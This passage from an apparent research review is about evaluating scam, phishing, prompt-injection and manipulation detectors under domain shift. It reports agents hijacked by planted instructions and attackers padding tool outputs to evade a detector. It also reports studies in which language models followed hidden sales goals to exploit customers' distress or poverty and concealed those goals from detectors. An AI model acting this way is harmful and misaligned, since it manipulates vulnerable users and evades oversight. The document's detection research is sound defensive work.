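Even with a whole domain held out, a detector may do well because harmless and manipulative messages differ in some irrelevant way. Matched pairs control for this by using two texts with almost the same wording, only one of which is manipulative. For example, changing "Sign" to "Forget" in the uncle's message "Sign the form giving up the flat tonight" removes the pressure on his niece to sign.

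A keyword list that includes "tonight" flags both versions, and the investment list flags neither. If a detector adds up word weights, the shared words add the same amount to both totals, so the difference between the totals is the weight of "sign" minus the weight of "forget", though rescaling for text length can change this slightly. The natural measure is the share of pairs in which the manipulative text scores higher, with ties counting half. A detector that relies on the subject or on general vocabulary will get about 0.5.

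The pairs need some variety, because if every harmless version contains "forget", a classifier trained on some pairs can learn that word and do well on the rest. Writers should therefore change different words in different pairs, and write the manipulative version first in some pairs and the harmless version first in others. Both versions in a pair also have to stay on the same side of a split.

Harmless texts that resemble attacks, or "hard negatives", are easier to collect than exact pairs and still make a test much harder. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of hard negatives. If 2% of records are attacks, its precision is 0.117 when all harmless records are ordinary and 0.039 when all are hard negatives. The best-ranking detector in *PIDS-Bench* separated attacks from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but any threshold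 that caught half of the attacks also flagged at least 15.5% of hard negatives. Alam and colleagues found that about three-quarters of phishing-website studies tested false alarms only on popular or reputable sites. They recommend adding little-known sites and sites that legitimately show another company's logo or payment button.

A trivial baseline is a detector that is too simple to recognise manipulation, such as one that looks only at text length. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.85 and the real detector gets 0.88, the test is poor evidence that the real detector recognises anything more than length. Abbasi and colleagues built a detector from ten simple features of an agent's behaviour, two of which recorded how much text the agent's tools had returned. When one domain was held out, a detector using only those two features scored within 0.053 AUROC of the one using all ten.

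Attackers can manipulate this cue because they write some of the text that the tools return. Padding each attack with 1,200 characters reduced a related detector's recall from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have hijacked the agents. In a second benchmark, the hijacked records had slightly longer tool outputs than the harmless ones, so the cue was reversed.

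### A held-out domain that wasn't new enough

The same researchers ran an experiment in which a word-based detector passed a held-out domain test and then failed completely elsewhere. They used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic records of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Each record lists the tools an agent called and what they returned. The detector, a TF-IDF classifier, read all of this text, including any instructions an attacker had planted. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training records.

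On the standard split, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.999, caught 76% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Holding out a domain from training barely lowered the AUROC, which was 0.980 for web tasks, 0.987 for coding, 0.989 for banking, 0.990 for email and 0.996 for medical tasks. Training-set size had little to do with these differences, since the held-out runs trained on 8,446 or 8,840 records and the standard split on 8,775.

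Abbasi and colleagues then tested a version of the classifier trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. They used 2,294 runs in which the attacker had succeeded and 392 without an attack. The AUROC was 0.520 (95% interval 0.473 to 0.565), no better than chance. At its training threshold, the classifier flagged none of the runs.

One language model wrote all of AgentDrift, including the standard and held-out-domain splits, and each type of record, such as harmless or attacked, followed its own template across domains. A harmless banking record therefore resembled a harmless medical record in ways that had nothing to do with hijacking. The classifier treated the word "2026" as the strongest evidence against an attack, and it appeared in 74% of harmless training records but under 5% of attacked ones. Removing digits, or replacing names, changed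 AUROC by at most 0.001, so the classifier must have had many other template words to use.

The researchers also trained a TF-IDF classifier on AgentDojo itself and tested it on unseen user tasks. Its AUROC was 0.996, so words could separate the classes there too. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, and a rule that searched only for those phrases reached an AUROC of 0.998. The classifier had probably learned to spot the benchmark's phrases rather than the behaviour of a hijacked agent.

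One detector, a small neural network, read the names of the tools an agent had called, in order. On held-out domains, its AUROC fell from 0.915–0.966 to 0.639–0.736. Each domain had its own tools, so every tool in the test was unknown to the network, and its training had included no unknown tools. Randomly hiding some tool names during training raised the AUROC on held-out domains to 0.747–0.870.

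One detector did transfer to AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, had an AUROC of 0.930 with an open model. It needs no training on either benchmark and doesn't read what the tools return. But with its own decision rule, only about 10% of its flags would be correct if 2% of runs were attacks.

AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in its tools, attacks, labels and source of records, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. One model also produced 81% of the hijacked runs, but another of the trained detectors still performed poorly even with an adjustment for this.

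### When false positives overrun their budget

Hakim and colleagues studied a milder failure, which occurs when an organisation sets a detector's threshold on public mail because it has no labelled mail of its own. They trained phishing detectors on older phishing and legitimate emails, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of held-out legitimate emails from the same collection. They then removed near copies of the training emails from DataPhish 2025 and applied the detectors to the rest at those thresholds.

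When the older legitimate mail came from the 2002 SpamAssassin collection, the TF-IDF classifier flagged 22.9% of the legitimate emails in DataPhish (95% interval 17.4% to 29.1%). Resampling whole families of rewritten emails made this interval about twice as wide as a formula for independent emails would have. A classifier that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, flagged 20.2%. At these rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 allowed by a 1% limit. Trained classifiers exceeded the limit by a factor of 9 to 94, depending on the source of the older legitimate mail. The worst result came with Ling-Spam, the archive of a single academic mailing list.

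Even with a stricter threshold, set above the score of every reserved legitimate email, the best trained classifier flagged 8.9% of legitimate emails in DataPhish.

The overrun came from the difference in legitimate mail, which shifted the detectors' scores, and not from changes in the phishing emails. In another test, the researchers kept the legitimate mail the same and switched from phishing written by people to phishing rewritten by language models, and no detector flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail.

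Their own detector, CyberCane, avoids some of this by scoring an email only on simple rules and its similarity to known phishing. Legitimate mail affects only the threshold. After calibration on the SpamAssassin mail, CyberCane flagged 5.4% of legitimate emails and caught 86.4% of phishing. A version that compared words instead of embeddings flagged a similar share of legitimate emails, 4.5%, but caught only 79.8% of phishing. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from leaving legitimate mail out of the score. CyberCane also failed when calibrated on Ling-Spam, flagging 26.9% of legitimate emails.

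### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

In a new domain, a detector may no longer score manipulative messages above harmless ones, or it may still rank them correctly but with all the scores shifted up or down, so that the old threshold is in the wrong place. To tell these problems apart, a tester needs both the AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold, measured on labelled messages from the new domain.

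| Detector and new material | AUROC | At the old threshold | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, from AgentDrift to AgentDojo | 0.520 | Flags nothing | Lost ranking |
| TF-IDF, from older mail to DataPhish | 0.977 | 22.9% false positives, budget 1% | Misplaced threshold |
| Embedding detector, AgentDrift banking held out | 0.917 | 34.5% recall, target 80% | Misplaced threshold |
| Investment list on housing (illustrative) | 0.51 | 8% recall | Almost no ranking |

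A detector's scores can shift in either direction in a new domain. Abbasi and colleagues also tested an embedding detector whose threshold was too high for banking, where it missed most attacks, and too low for web tasks, where false positives rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

Recalibration, which means choosing a new threshold, can't help if the detector no longer tends to score manipulative messages higher than harmless ones. If it still does, and only the threshold is misplaced, the simplest method is to take labelled harmless messages from the new domain and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This takes a fair number of messages. Even with 400, of which 4 exceed the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%.

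Recalibration also lowers recall. At the old threshold, the TF-IDF classifier caught 98.2% of the phishing in DataPhish, but with false positives held to 1% it would have caught 67.8%. A classifier trained and calibrated on DataPhish caught 85.7% with 0.8% false positives. The comparison is rough because the test emails weren't identical, but it suggests that the transferred classifier had lost some of its ability to rank phishing above legitimate email among the highest-scoring emails. This loss is hard to see from the AUROC of 0.977.

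An organisation without labels can try to estimate the threshold from its unlabelled mail. Hakim and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores and treated the lower one as legitimate mail. For detectors whose thresholds were first set on SpamAssassin mail, this reduced the best trained classifier's false-positive rate on DataPhish to 5.0%, still five times the budget. CyberCane's rate fell to 0.3%, but its recall fell to 62%. When the researchers moved detectors between older mail collections, the method brought the best trained classifier's false-positive rate to between 0.2% and 3.4%. The method relies on the scores forming two distinct groups, which may not happen if only 1 message in 200 is manipulative.

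## What tests on scams and phishing found

In tests on real scams, some detectors missed almost everything from a new source. Others, including one built from plain word lists, ranked unfamiliar material nearly as well as familiar material. The registries that protect most web users fall in between, and they catch some kinds of scam much better than others.

### Four protection systems and 4,042 scam sites

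The system described in *ReDence* uses two small language models to investigate a website. It follows links, fills in forms with invented details, and searches the web to check the site's claims. From 1 to 28 October 2026, its developers ran it on a public feed of web addresses with newly issued security certificates. The feed supplied 21.7 million addresses, of which 552,809 led to a working site. The system flagged 4,054 sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams.

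The researchers then opened each confirmed site in browsers protected by Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen, Malwarebytes Browser Guard or Norton Safe Web. At the first check, coverage ranged from 15.2% of the sites (SmartScreen) to 20.1% (Norton). Together, the four systems covered only 27.5%.

The four systems did far better on credential phishing, in which a site tries to steal login details, than on other scams. At least one system warned about 61.2% of the 934 credential-phishing sites, but only 17.4% of the other 3,108 scams. The subject of the scam also made a large difference. In the table below, each range runs from the worst system to the best.

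| Type of scam | Sites | Coverage at first check | Coverage after a week | Offline at first check | Offline after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 374 | 36–52% | 70–81% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Tech support | 161 | 27–39% | 53–66% | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| Investment | 473 | 13–17% | 29–44% | 16.5% | 37.6% |
| Employment | 367 | 8–12% | 20–36% | 13.4% | 33.2% |
| Rental | 93 | 4–10% | 14–33% | 9.7% | 29.5% |
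| Home improvement | 83 | 5–11% | 12–34% | 6.0% | 21.7% |

This pattern would appear if the registries got most of their entries from phishing. The researchers point out that automated defences have concentrated on credential phishing, so rental and home-improvement scams may be close to an unseen domain for these systems. But the study doesn't record where each company finds its entries, and there are other possible explanations, such as phishing being easier to detect and report. A fake bank login page copies a known brand, so software can often recognise it from a single page and the bank has a strong reason to report it, whereas a fake roofing company may look just like an honest one until a customer pays.

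The coverage figures have two other limits. Chrome ran with a setting that also checks for threats Google hasn't listed yet, so a plain lookup might have caught fewer sites. And the 4,042 sites are only those that ReDence found. The researchers checked a random 2,000 of the 548,755 sites that it had passed as harmless, and found one scam. That suggests it missed about 270 scams in total, but because the estimate rests on one case, the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 1,550. Nobody knows how many of the missed scams the four systems would have caught.

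### How quickly entries go out of date

Once a scam site goes offline, its registry entry no longer protects anyone, and the scammer can reopen the same site at an unlisted address. Of 4,042 sites, 17.7% were offline at the first check and 41.3% were offline a week later, so about 29% of the sites that were up at the first check went offline within a week.

The researchers probably sped this up by reporting every site to its hosting company. Hosts confirmed that the reports contributed to 583 takedowns, and roughly 950 sites went offline during the week. If all 583 would otherwise have stayed online, about 11% of the sites would have gone offline that week without the reports. The ordinary weekly rate is probably between 11% and 29%.

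How quickly scam sites disappear also depends on the type of scam. Of the bank-impersonation sites still up at the first check, about 64% disappeared within a week, compared with 17% of the home-improvement sites. Registry entries therefore stay useful longest for home-improvement scams, but the registries didn't list most of those sites. They also took longer to add the ones they did list, with median delays of 71 to 154 hours, compared with 20 to 32 hours for bank impersonation.

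For bank impersonation, listing sites quickly matters more than eventually listing many of them. The best of the four systems covered 81% of these sites after a week, but 80.5% of the sites were offline by then. The short-lived financial scam sites that Kotzias and colleagues studied pose the same problem.

The researchers also reported all the sites to the four companies, so the rise in coverage over the week doesn't measure how fast the systems find scams by themselves. For 412 sites, at least one company confirmed that a report had helped. Almost three-quarters of those confirmations involved scams other than credential phishing, so outside reports seem especially useful for the kinds of scam the registries cover poorly.

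### Scam categories left out of training

The same researchers tested ReDence on scam categories that were missing from its training data. They used complaints to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, to find training websites in seven categories, including online shopping, loans and jobs. They then used later complaints to build a test set of 1,551 scam sites, including 308 from five new categories: bank impersonation, government impersonation, travel, home improvement and fake invoices.

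ReDence caught 98% of the scams in both the whole test set and the new categories. Its precision was 97% overall and 95% in the new categories. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.97 overall and 0.96 in the new categories. The larger language model that produced ReDence's training examples had an F1 score of 0.82 both overall and in the new categories, so the new categories probably weren't unusually easy.

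However, these kinds of scam weren't completely new to ReDence. Its instructions include the Bureau's scam categories, and its language models had presumably already learned from text describing such scams. ReDence can also search the web, where it may have found complaints about the scam sites in the test, since people had already reported each one. This was less likely in the October run, which used newly certified addresses. ReDence found 609 scams there from five further categories, including rental, charity and tech support scams, but the researchers couldn't measure its recall for each category.

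Detectors with fixed features did worse on the same test set. BeyondPhish, which was designed for fraudulent shopping sites, examines preset features of a site's content, web address and social media accounts. It caught 81.9% of online shopping scams, but only 44.2% of job scams and 17.9% of prize-draw scams. The last figure is based on only 39 sites, of which it caught 7, but even the upper end of its 95% interval (9% to 33%) is far below the result for shopping. All three categories are among ReDence's seven training categories, but job and prize-draw scams are well outside what BeyondPhish was designed to detect.

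URLNet, a neural network that reads only the web address, caught 19% of the scams and had an accuracy of 41%. Answering "scam" every time would have scored 51%. In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) report that a web-address model trained mostly on addresses beginning with "www" treated the bare address google.com as phishing. Their best web-address model had an AUROC of 0.999 on randomly held-out addresses, but a random split is unlikely to expose this kind of mistake. They now check each address against a list of 10,000 popular sites before the model's score can count.

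### Fine-tuned classifiers on unfamiliar messages

Developers seldom test email classifiers on mail from unfamiliar sources, according to *AURA* (2026), a study of email threat detection. One exception was a spam detector that was 99.05% accurate on familiar mail and caught 89.7% of the spam in an unseen collection. The first figure is accuracy and the second is recall, so the drop in performance can't be calculated from them, but the detector clearly still worked on the unseen mail.

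Another classifier did much worse on new data. For *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid contributors, and labelled each one "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 messages, 400 per label. It correctly labelled 59% of 300 other messages from the same collection. When a security company ran it on 59,991 of its own samples, accuracy dropped to 39.3%, below the 51.8% it would have reached by labelling every sample "scam".

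Some of that drop could come from the mix of labels, because the 300 test messages had equal numbers of each label and the company's data didn't. Averaging recall over the three labels removes this effect. BERT's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Guessing gives 0.33, so BERT lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model that the researchers used without fine-tuning, fell from 0.535 to 0.527.

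The researchers describe the company's samples as unseen, but they didn't hold out any type of scam, so the samples may well include the same scams as the training data. The difference could lie in the subjects, the wording, the format of the messages or the way the company applied the "uncertain" label. The result is good evidence that BERT depended on its original collection, but weaker evidence about new domains.

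Llama's results were stable, but it flagged too many clean messages to be ready for use as a filter. On the public messages, it recognised 92% of the scams but only 43% of the clean messages. A smaller version, Llama 3 8B, recognised 98.5% of the scams but only 2% of the clean messages, so it called nearly everything a scam. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages posted on Reddit, also found that language models often flag harmless messages, and concluded that none of the models it tested was good enough to deploy. The models handled scams that follow a fixed template well, but struggled with romance and "wrong number" scams, which try to start a conversation. The opening message of such a scam may contain nothing suspicious. Topcuoglu and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

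Topcuoglu and colleagues also added a list of twelve common warning signs, such as urgency and unusual payment methods, to each language model's instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of clean messages it recognised from 3% to 42%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 96% to 92%. The model used the list as a description of what to look for, rather than matching the words on it as a keyword detector would.

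Adding the results of a web-address lookup lowered recall on scams from 83% to 11% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 88% to 49% for GPT-4o. The models had instructions to answer "scam" if the lookup rated an address as unsafe. They may have taken a favourable rating as a sign that the whole message was safe, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. Anyone who combines a registry with a language model should check for this problem, since a new scam will usually have no unfavourable entry.

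### What raised recall from 0.8% to 87.3%

Ismail and colleagues had a more extreme failure with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. An early version of their email classifier caught 0.8% of real phishing emails held out of training. The final version caught 87.3%, or 322 of the 369 phishing emails in its test set. If the early version was tested on the same emails, it caught 3 of them.

The main change in the final version was that the researchers moved about 85% of their real phishing collections into training and kept the remaining 15% as the test set. They kept all emails from the same campaign on one side of the split and removed near-duplicates. The 87.3% is therefore a fair measure of how well the classifier recognises new campaigns from collections it was trained on, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise phishing from other collections.

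The researchers made other changes at the same time. They limited how many emails each source could contribute, so that no single source's vocabulary would dominate. They added matched pairs of difficult phishing emails and nearly identical legitimate ones. In some emails, they also added spelling noise and replaced letters with similar-looking characters. Any of these changes might have helped, but the study had no version that left out only the real phishing, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. A few hundred labelled messages from the new source may help a maintainer more than any adjustment to the old material, but this study can't confirm that.

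### Professional style as a false sign of safety

Some classifiers learn to treat a certain style of writing as evidence that an email is safe. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model). They fine-tuned one version of each model on emails from Enron, an American energy company, and another on a mixture of Enron emails, SpamAssassin emails and more recent phishing.

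The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's verdict, to examine the errors of the Gemma model trained on the mixture. In one case, the model classified a computer-security newsletter as legitimate, although the dataset labelled it as spam. The words "Security" and "Industry News" had pushed the verdict towards legitimate, and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which had pushed it towards spam. They concluded that the model had learned to associate a formal, corporate style with legitimate mail. A phishing email in the same style might get through.

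This is a plausible account of the errors, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers selected by hand. The newsletter is also an awkward example, since an email can be unwanted without being manipulative. Some of the labels are also wrong. One email opened like a classic advance-fee fraud, asking the reader for confidence in a "transaction", but it was labeled legitimate. The researchers checked 54,743 labels with the Gemma model, which predicted a different label with high confidence in 18% of cases. They didn't verify most of these mismatches by hand, so the true error rate in the labels is unknown.

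The study's scores provide little evidence about performance in new domains, despite its title. Llama's F1 score was 0.78 when the researchers trained and tested it on Enron mail, and 0.66 when they trained and tested it on the mixture. In both cases the test emails came from the same collections as the training emails, although the researchers call the lower score a failure to generalise. Gemma's score rose from 0.60 on Enron to 0.91 on the mixture. These figures show how well each model learned from varied data. Measuring transfer would require testing the Enron-trained models on the other collections and reporting those scores separately.

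The researchers also trained the models to name warning signs, such as threats, urgency or requests for passwords, before giving a verdict. Gemma's F1 score on the mixture fell from 0.91 to 0.70 and Mistral's from 0.84 to 0.76, while Llama's rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Asking a model to explain its verdict in terms of tactics evidently doesn't guarantee a better one, even though it might be expected to steer the model away from superficial style.

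### A word list that transferred

A detector built from fourteen short word lists kept most of its ability to rank emails from new sources. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026) wrote the lists by hand for *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*. Most cover tactics or emotions, such as urgency, trust, authority, greed and fear, while others cover features such as formal language and technical discussion. The detector calculates the share of each email's words that appear on each list, and a logistic regression learns one weight per list.

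The researchers suspected that three of the lists, for technical discussion, marketing and sexual content, mainly helped the detector recognise particular email collections. Technical discussion, for instance, occurred almost only in legitimate mail. Their main version therefore used the other eleven lists, and they trained it on five email collections at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC was 0.71 on the four collections that contained both malicious and legitimate mail, compared with 0.73 on a random split of the same data.

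With all fourteen lists, AUROC was 0.82 on a random split but again averaged 0.71 on new sources. The three extra lists improved the results on familiar mail but not the average on new mail. They raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.80 on one collection and lowered it from 0.70 to 0.62 on another, so a test on either collection alone would have been misleading.

An AUROC of 0.71 still leaves many errors. On a random split, the eleven-list version caught 86% of malicious emails but also flagged 46% of legitimate ones. Urgency was a particularly weak sign because legitimate office email also often mentions deadlines. Hamid and colleagues suggest using the lists to explain why another classifier flagged an email, not as a standalone detector.

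The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. Two of the collections contain only malicious mail, so accuracy on them equals recall. The detector caught 77% of the emails in a collection of advance-fee frauds, which typically promise the reader a fortune, but only 29% of those in the Nazario phishing collection.

The weights may explain the Nazario result. Words about trust, greed and excitement counted towards a malicious verdict, but words about fear and authority counted towards a legitimate one. The fear list included "risk", "problem" and "error", and the authority list included "department" and "team", all of which are common in ordinary office mail. A threat to suspend someone's account could therefore make an email look safer. Hamid and colleagues suspect that such threats were rare in their data, but they didn't examine the tactics in each collection, so this explanation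 remains a guess.

The test was also not fully independent. The researchers developed the lists by reading known phishing and legitimate emails, and chose which three lists to drop using data that included the held-out sources. A stricter test would have finalized the lists before anyone looked at the sixth collection.

### Why some detectors lost so little

The table below collects the results. The scores in different rows use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

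| Study | Detector | What was new | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReDence* | Language models that investigate websites | Five scam categories | F1 0.97 (all twelve categories) | F1 0.96 |
| *AURA* (earlier work it reviews) | Spam detector | Email collection | 99.05% accuracy | 89.7% recall |
| Topcuoglu and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT | Source of messages | Average recall 0.59 | Average recall 0.42 |
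| Topcuoglu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | Source of messages | Average recall 0.535 | Average recall 0.527 |
| Ismail and colleagues | DistilBERT, early version | Real phishing emails | Not comparable | 0.8% recall |
| Ismail and colleagues | DistilBERT, final version | Campaigns from familiar collections | Not comparable | 87.3% recall |
| Bobe and colleagues | Three fine-tuned language models | Individual emails only | F1 0.60 to 0.91 | No separate score |
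| Hamid and colleagues | Eleven word lists | Email collection | AUROC 0.73 | AUROC 0.71 on average |
| Hamid and colleagues | Fourteen word lists | Email collection | AUROC 0.82 | AUROC 0.71 on average |

The detectors with small losses had less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one collection. The eleven-list detector has only eleven weights to learn, so it can't give a separate weight to a company's name or a mailing list's footer. The researchers didn't fine-tune Llama, so it learned nothing from their messages. ReDence learned from particular websites, but it also checks for evidence beyond a page's wording. For example, it detected that a countdown on a fake prize page restarted after reaching zero. That check doesn't depend on which prize the page offers.

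A simple detector can still learn the wrong thing, as the three extra word lists show, and a complex one doesn't always fail. The CyberCane researchers' TF-IDF classifier, which has a separate weight for every word, still ranked phishing well on a newer collection but flagged far too much legitimate mail. Hamid and colleagues trained a similar classifier that reached 98.5% accuracy on a random split, but they didn't test it on a held-out source, where it might beat the word lists by a wide margin or lose most of its advantage.

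A detector's performance can also drop only slightly on new material because it was already poor on familiar material. Buyers need to know how well a detector works on new material, and tests on familiar material can rank detectors in the wrong order. On the messages that Topcuoglu and colleagues collected, BERT had a higher average recall than Llama 3.1 70B and costs much less to run, but Llama did better on the company's samples.

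## What tests on manipulation by AI assistants and in persuasive text found

The five studies below tested trained classifiers, language models acting as judges, and hand-written pattern filters. Their evidence is indirect, because none of them compiled a keyword list and a scam registry from some domains and then measured both on manipulation from other domains. Most of the material they used contained little that could be looked up in a registry, since a chatbot's reply can manipulate a customer without containing a phone number or a web address.

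### An experiment with hidden sales goals

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest of these studies to test whether an outsider who sees only the conversation can tell that a company's assistant is exploiting a customer. They wrote 540 scenarios, 45 in each of 12 domains, in which a customer has to choose between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. They asked each language model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the scenario for that model only if it clearly favoured one. Then, in instructions hidden from the customer, they told the model to get the customer to choose the other option, so that it would be going against its own advice.

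Each customer also disclosed anxiety, a lack of money, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to talk to. In a control version, the customer said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The instructions came in five versions. One gave no goal, one stated the goal openly to the model, one told the model to hide the goal from the customer, one presented the goal as company policy, and one offered points for success. With two replies for every combination, 15 models produced 619,600 replies.

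Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instructions. In one scenario, the company wanted to keep a customer with a head injury at home instead of in an emergency room. Gemini 3.6 Flash told the customer that "since you're feeling so overwhelmed right now", the best thing was to rest and sleep it off. A detector that looks for investment phrases would miss this reply because it contains none.

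Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on three tasks: finding exploitative pushes among all replies, telling them from ordinary selling, and telling whether a push came from a company's goal or from the model's own preference. They trained TF-IDF classifiers and two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on replies that nine open models (which anyone can download) gave when they had an openly stated goal. The test replies came from new scenarios and covered all four versions of the goal. Some came from six closed models that had supplied no training data.

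| Task | AUROC, TF-IDF with logistic regression | AUROC, fine-tuned language models |
|---|---|---|
| Find exploitative pushes among all replies | 0.83–0.86 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Tell exploitation from ordinary selling | 0.67–0.70 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Tell whether the company set a goal | 0.84–0.87 | 0.86–0.90 |

The TF-IDF classifier was weak at the second task, but new models did not lower its score, which was 0.69 on the open models and 0.70 on the closed ones. Pushing affects a reply's vocabulary, but a kind sentence about someone's money troubles can use nearly the same words as one that exploits them. The fine-tuned models had some of the same trouble. On the open models, DeBERTa missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes when the customer had disclosed a weakness, compared with 8% to 16% in the control conversations.

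Large language models with no training on the task did worse than the best TF-IDF classifier. On the second task, the classifier averaged 0.70, GPT-5.4-mini 0.67 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.64, although the language models judged only replies with an openly stated goal. Topcuoglu and colleagues found the reverse on a security company's scam samples. One possible reason for the difference is that the definition of exploitation here is narrow, and the trained detectors had thousands of examples to learn it from.

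### Why adding up word weights isn't enough

When the researchers gave the detectors the customer's message as well as the reply, DeBERTa's average AUROC on the second task rose from 0.87 to 0.91, but the TF-IDF classifier's fell from 0.70 to 0.68. A test with matched messages helps explain the difference. The researchers took replies that pushed an option, replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, had the labelling models judge each new pair, and then examined the replies whose label had changed.

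Suppose an assistant writes, "With things so tight, the voucher is your best choice." This reply exploits what the customer said if the customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now," but not if they wrote "Money is not an issue for me right now." A detector given only the reply gets identical text with both labels, so it can't beat chance. The customer's message alone gave 59% accuracy. DeBERTa reached 96% when given both the message and the reply.

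A classifier that adds up word weights can't do this. A second reply, "As money is no worry, treat yourself to the upgrade," exploits only the customer who isn't short of money. To classify the first reply correctly in both conversations, the classifier has to give the "tight" message a higher total than the "not an issue" message, but classifying the second reply correctly requires the opposite. No set of weights can do both, apart from small effects of rescaling for text length. A keyword list has the same limitation unless someone writes a rule for each combination.

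The matched pairs are somewhat artificial. The labelling models rated only 14% of the pairs with swapped messages as natural, but DeBERTa's accuracy on those was still 94%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned detectors depended on a few telltale phrases. They had Phi-4, another language model, paraphrase every reply, first freely and then without the most predictive phrases, such as "since you". AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.854 with free paraphrasing and to 0.835 with the phrases banned. A keyword list of the banned phrases would have found nothing in the second set of paraphrases, so the detectors evidently used much more than those phrases, though text paraphrased by a single language model may have regularities of its own. They report this test only for the fine-tuned detectors.

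### New domains, new weaknesses and concealed goals

Leaving a whole domain out of training while keeping the customers' stock sentences the same lowered the fine-tuned detectors' AUROC only from 0.886 to 0.884. The researchers didn't run this test on the TF-IDF classifier.

Leaving one of the four disclosed situations out of training reduced the detector's performance far more. AUROC was 0.730, compared with 0.840 for a control detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. The researchers suggest this is because models use different tactics in different situations. When customers disclosed distress, models mostly promised emotional relief (about 70% of the exploitative sentences). When customers lacked money, models mostly presented the cost as a saving or an investment (72% to 77%). When customers had nobody to talk to, models often offered to be the one they could rely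 on, so leaving out that situation removes many of the examples of that tactic.

Some of the 11-point loss could well be due to wording rather than the tactic, because leaving out a situation also removes its stock sentence. Unfamiliar phrasings alone caused a 6.2-point loss, although the two figures come from detectors trained on different amounts of data.

On the third task, deciding whether a company had set a goal, AUROC fell when the instructions told the assistant to hide the goal. It dropped from 0.949 to 0.612 on the open models and from 0.937 to 0.533, close to chance, on the closed models. The results varied with the style of concealment. AUROC was 0.883 when the instructions told models to write like a caring friend, but 0.480 when they asked for plain facts only. Two human annotators also had difficulty, judging 50 pushes with concealed goals correctly 56% and 66% of the time.

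A detector trained on replies with concealed goals learned from different cues and reached 0.955 on other such replies, so the concealed goals did leave traces. Detectors trained on a mixture of all four versions of the goal scored 0.843 on the closed models' concealed goals, up from 0.533, with little loss elsewhere.

The third task was also where the TF-IDF classifier came closest to the fine-tuned models. This suggests both relied heavily on the wording of an openly stated goal, and some replies did repeat the "company policy" instruction to the customer. Detection of exploitation, by contrast, stayed at about 0.89 to 0.90 when the goal was concealed. An auditor could therefore show that an assistant had exploited a customer without being able to show that the company had told it to.

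All these figures come from single replies in invented English conversations. The test sets also exclude replies that the two labelling models classified differently, so they probably contain fewer borderline cases than real chats.

### A familiar tactic on a new topic

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found that detection was much worse when the same manipulation moved to another topic. They made language models manipulate users in ten ways, each on two topics. For commercial manipulation, one version promoted Mercedes in answers about cars and the other promoted Lenovo in answers about laptops. For false authority, one version invented credentials when answering legal questions and the other did so when answering scientific ones.

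They then trained a classifier for each type of manipulation, using embeddings of the question and answer. The training data contained manipulative and harmless answers on the first topic, but only harmless answers on the second. The classifiers did well on new answers from the same mixture, but did very poorly on manipulative answers about the second topic, with F1 scores below 0.15 for several types. That second test set contained only manipulative answers, so an F1 score below 0.15 would mean the classifier caught less than about 8% of them (its recall).

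The training data could explain much of the failure. Every answer about laptops in it was harmless, so the classifier could have learned to associate laptops with safety. That makes this test harder than one on a domain absent from the training data.

Even so, a real service could easily be in the same position, because harmless messages about housing are easy to collect but labelled examples of manipulative ones are scarce. Adding the harmless messages to the training data to reduce false alarms may lead the detector to classify anything about housing as safe. Using them only to set the detector's threshold avoids that risk.

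Leaving the second topic out of training altogether caused the opposite error, and the classifiers often flagged harmless answers about it. Detection of a few types of manipulation transferred moderately well, but after a closer look, Srivastav and colleagues attributed this to formulaic phrases in the answers.

### Judging with and without a named tactic

The same researchers also asked language models to judge the answers, half of which were manipulative, using three kinds of instructions. The first specified which type of manipulation to look for, the second defined all ten types, and the third was only a general request to look for manipulation.

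| Judge | Instructions | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
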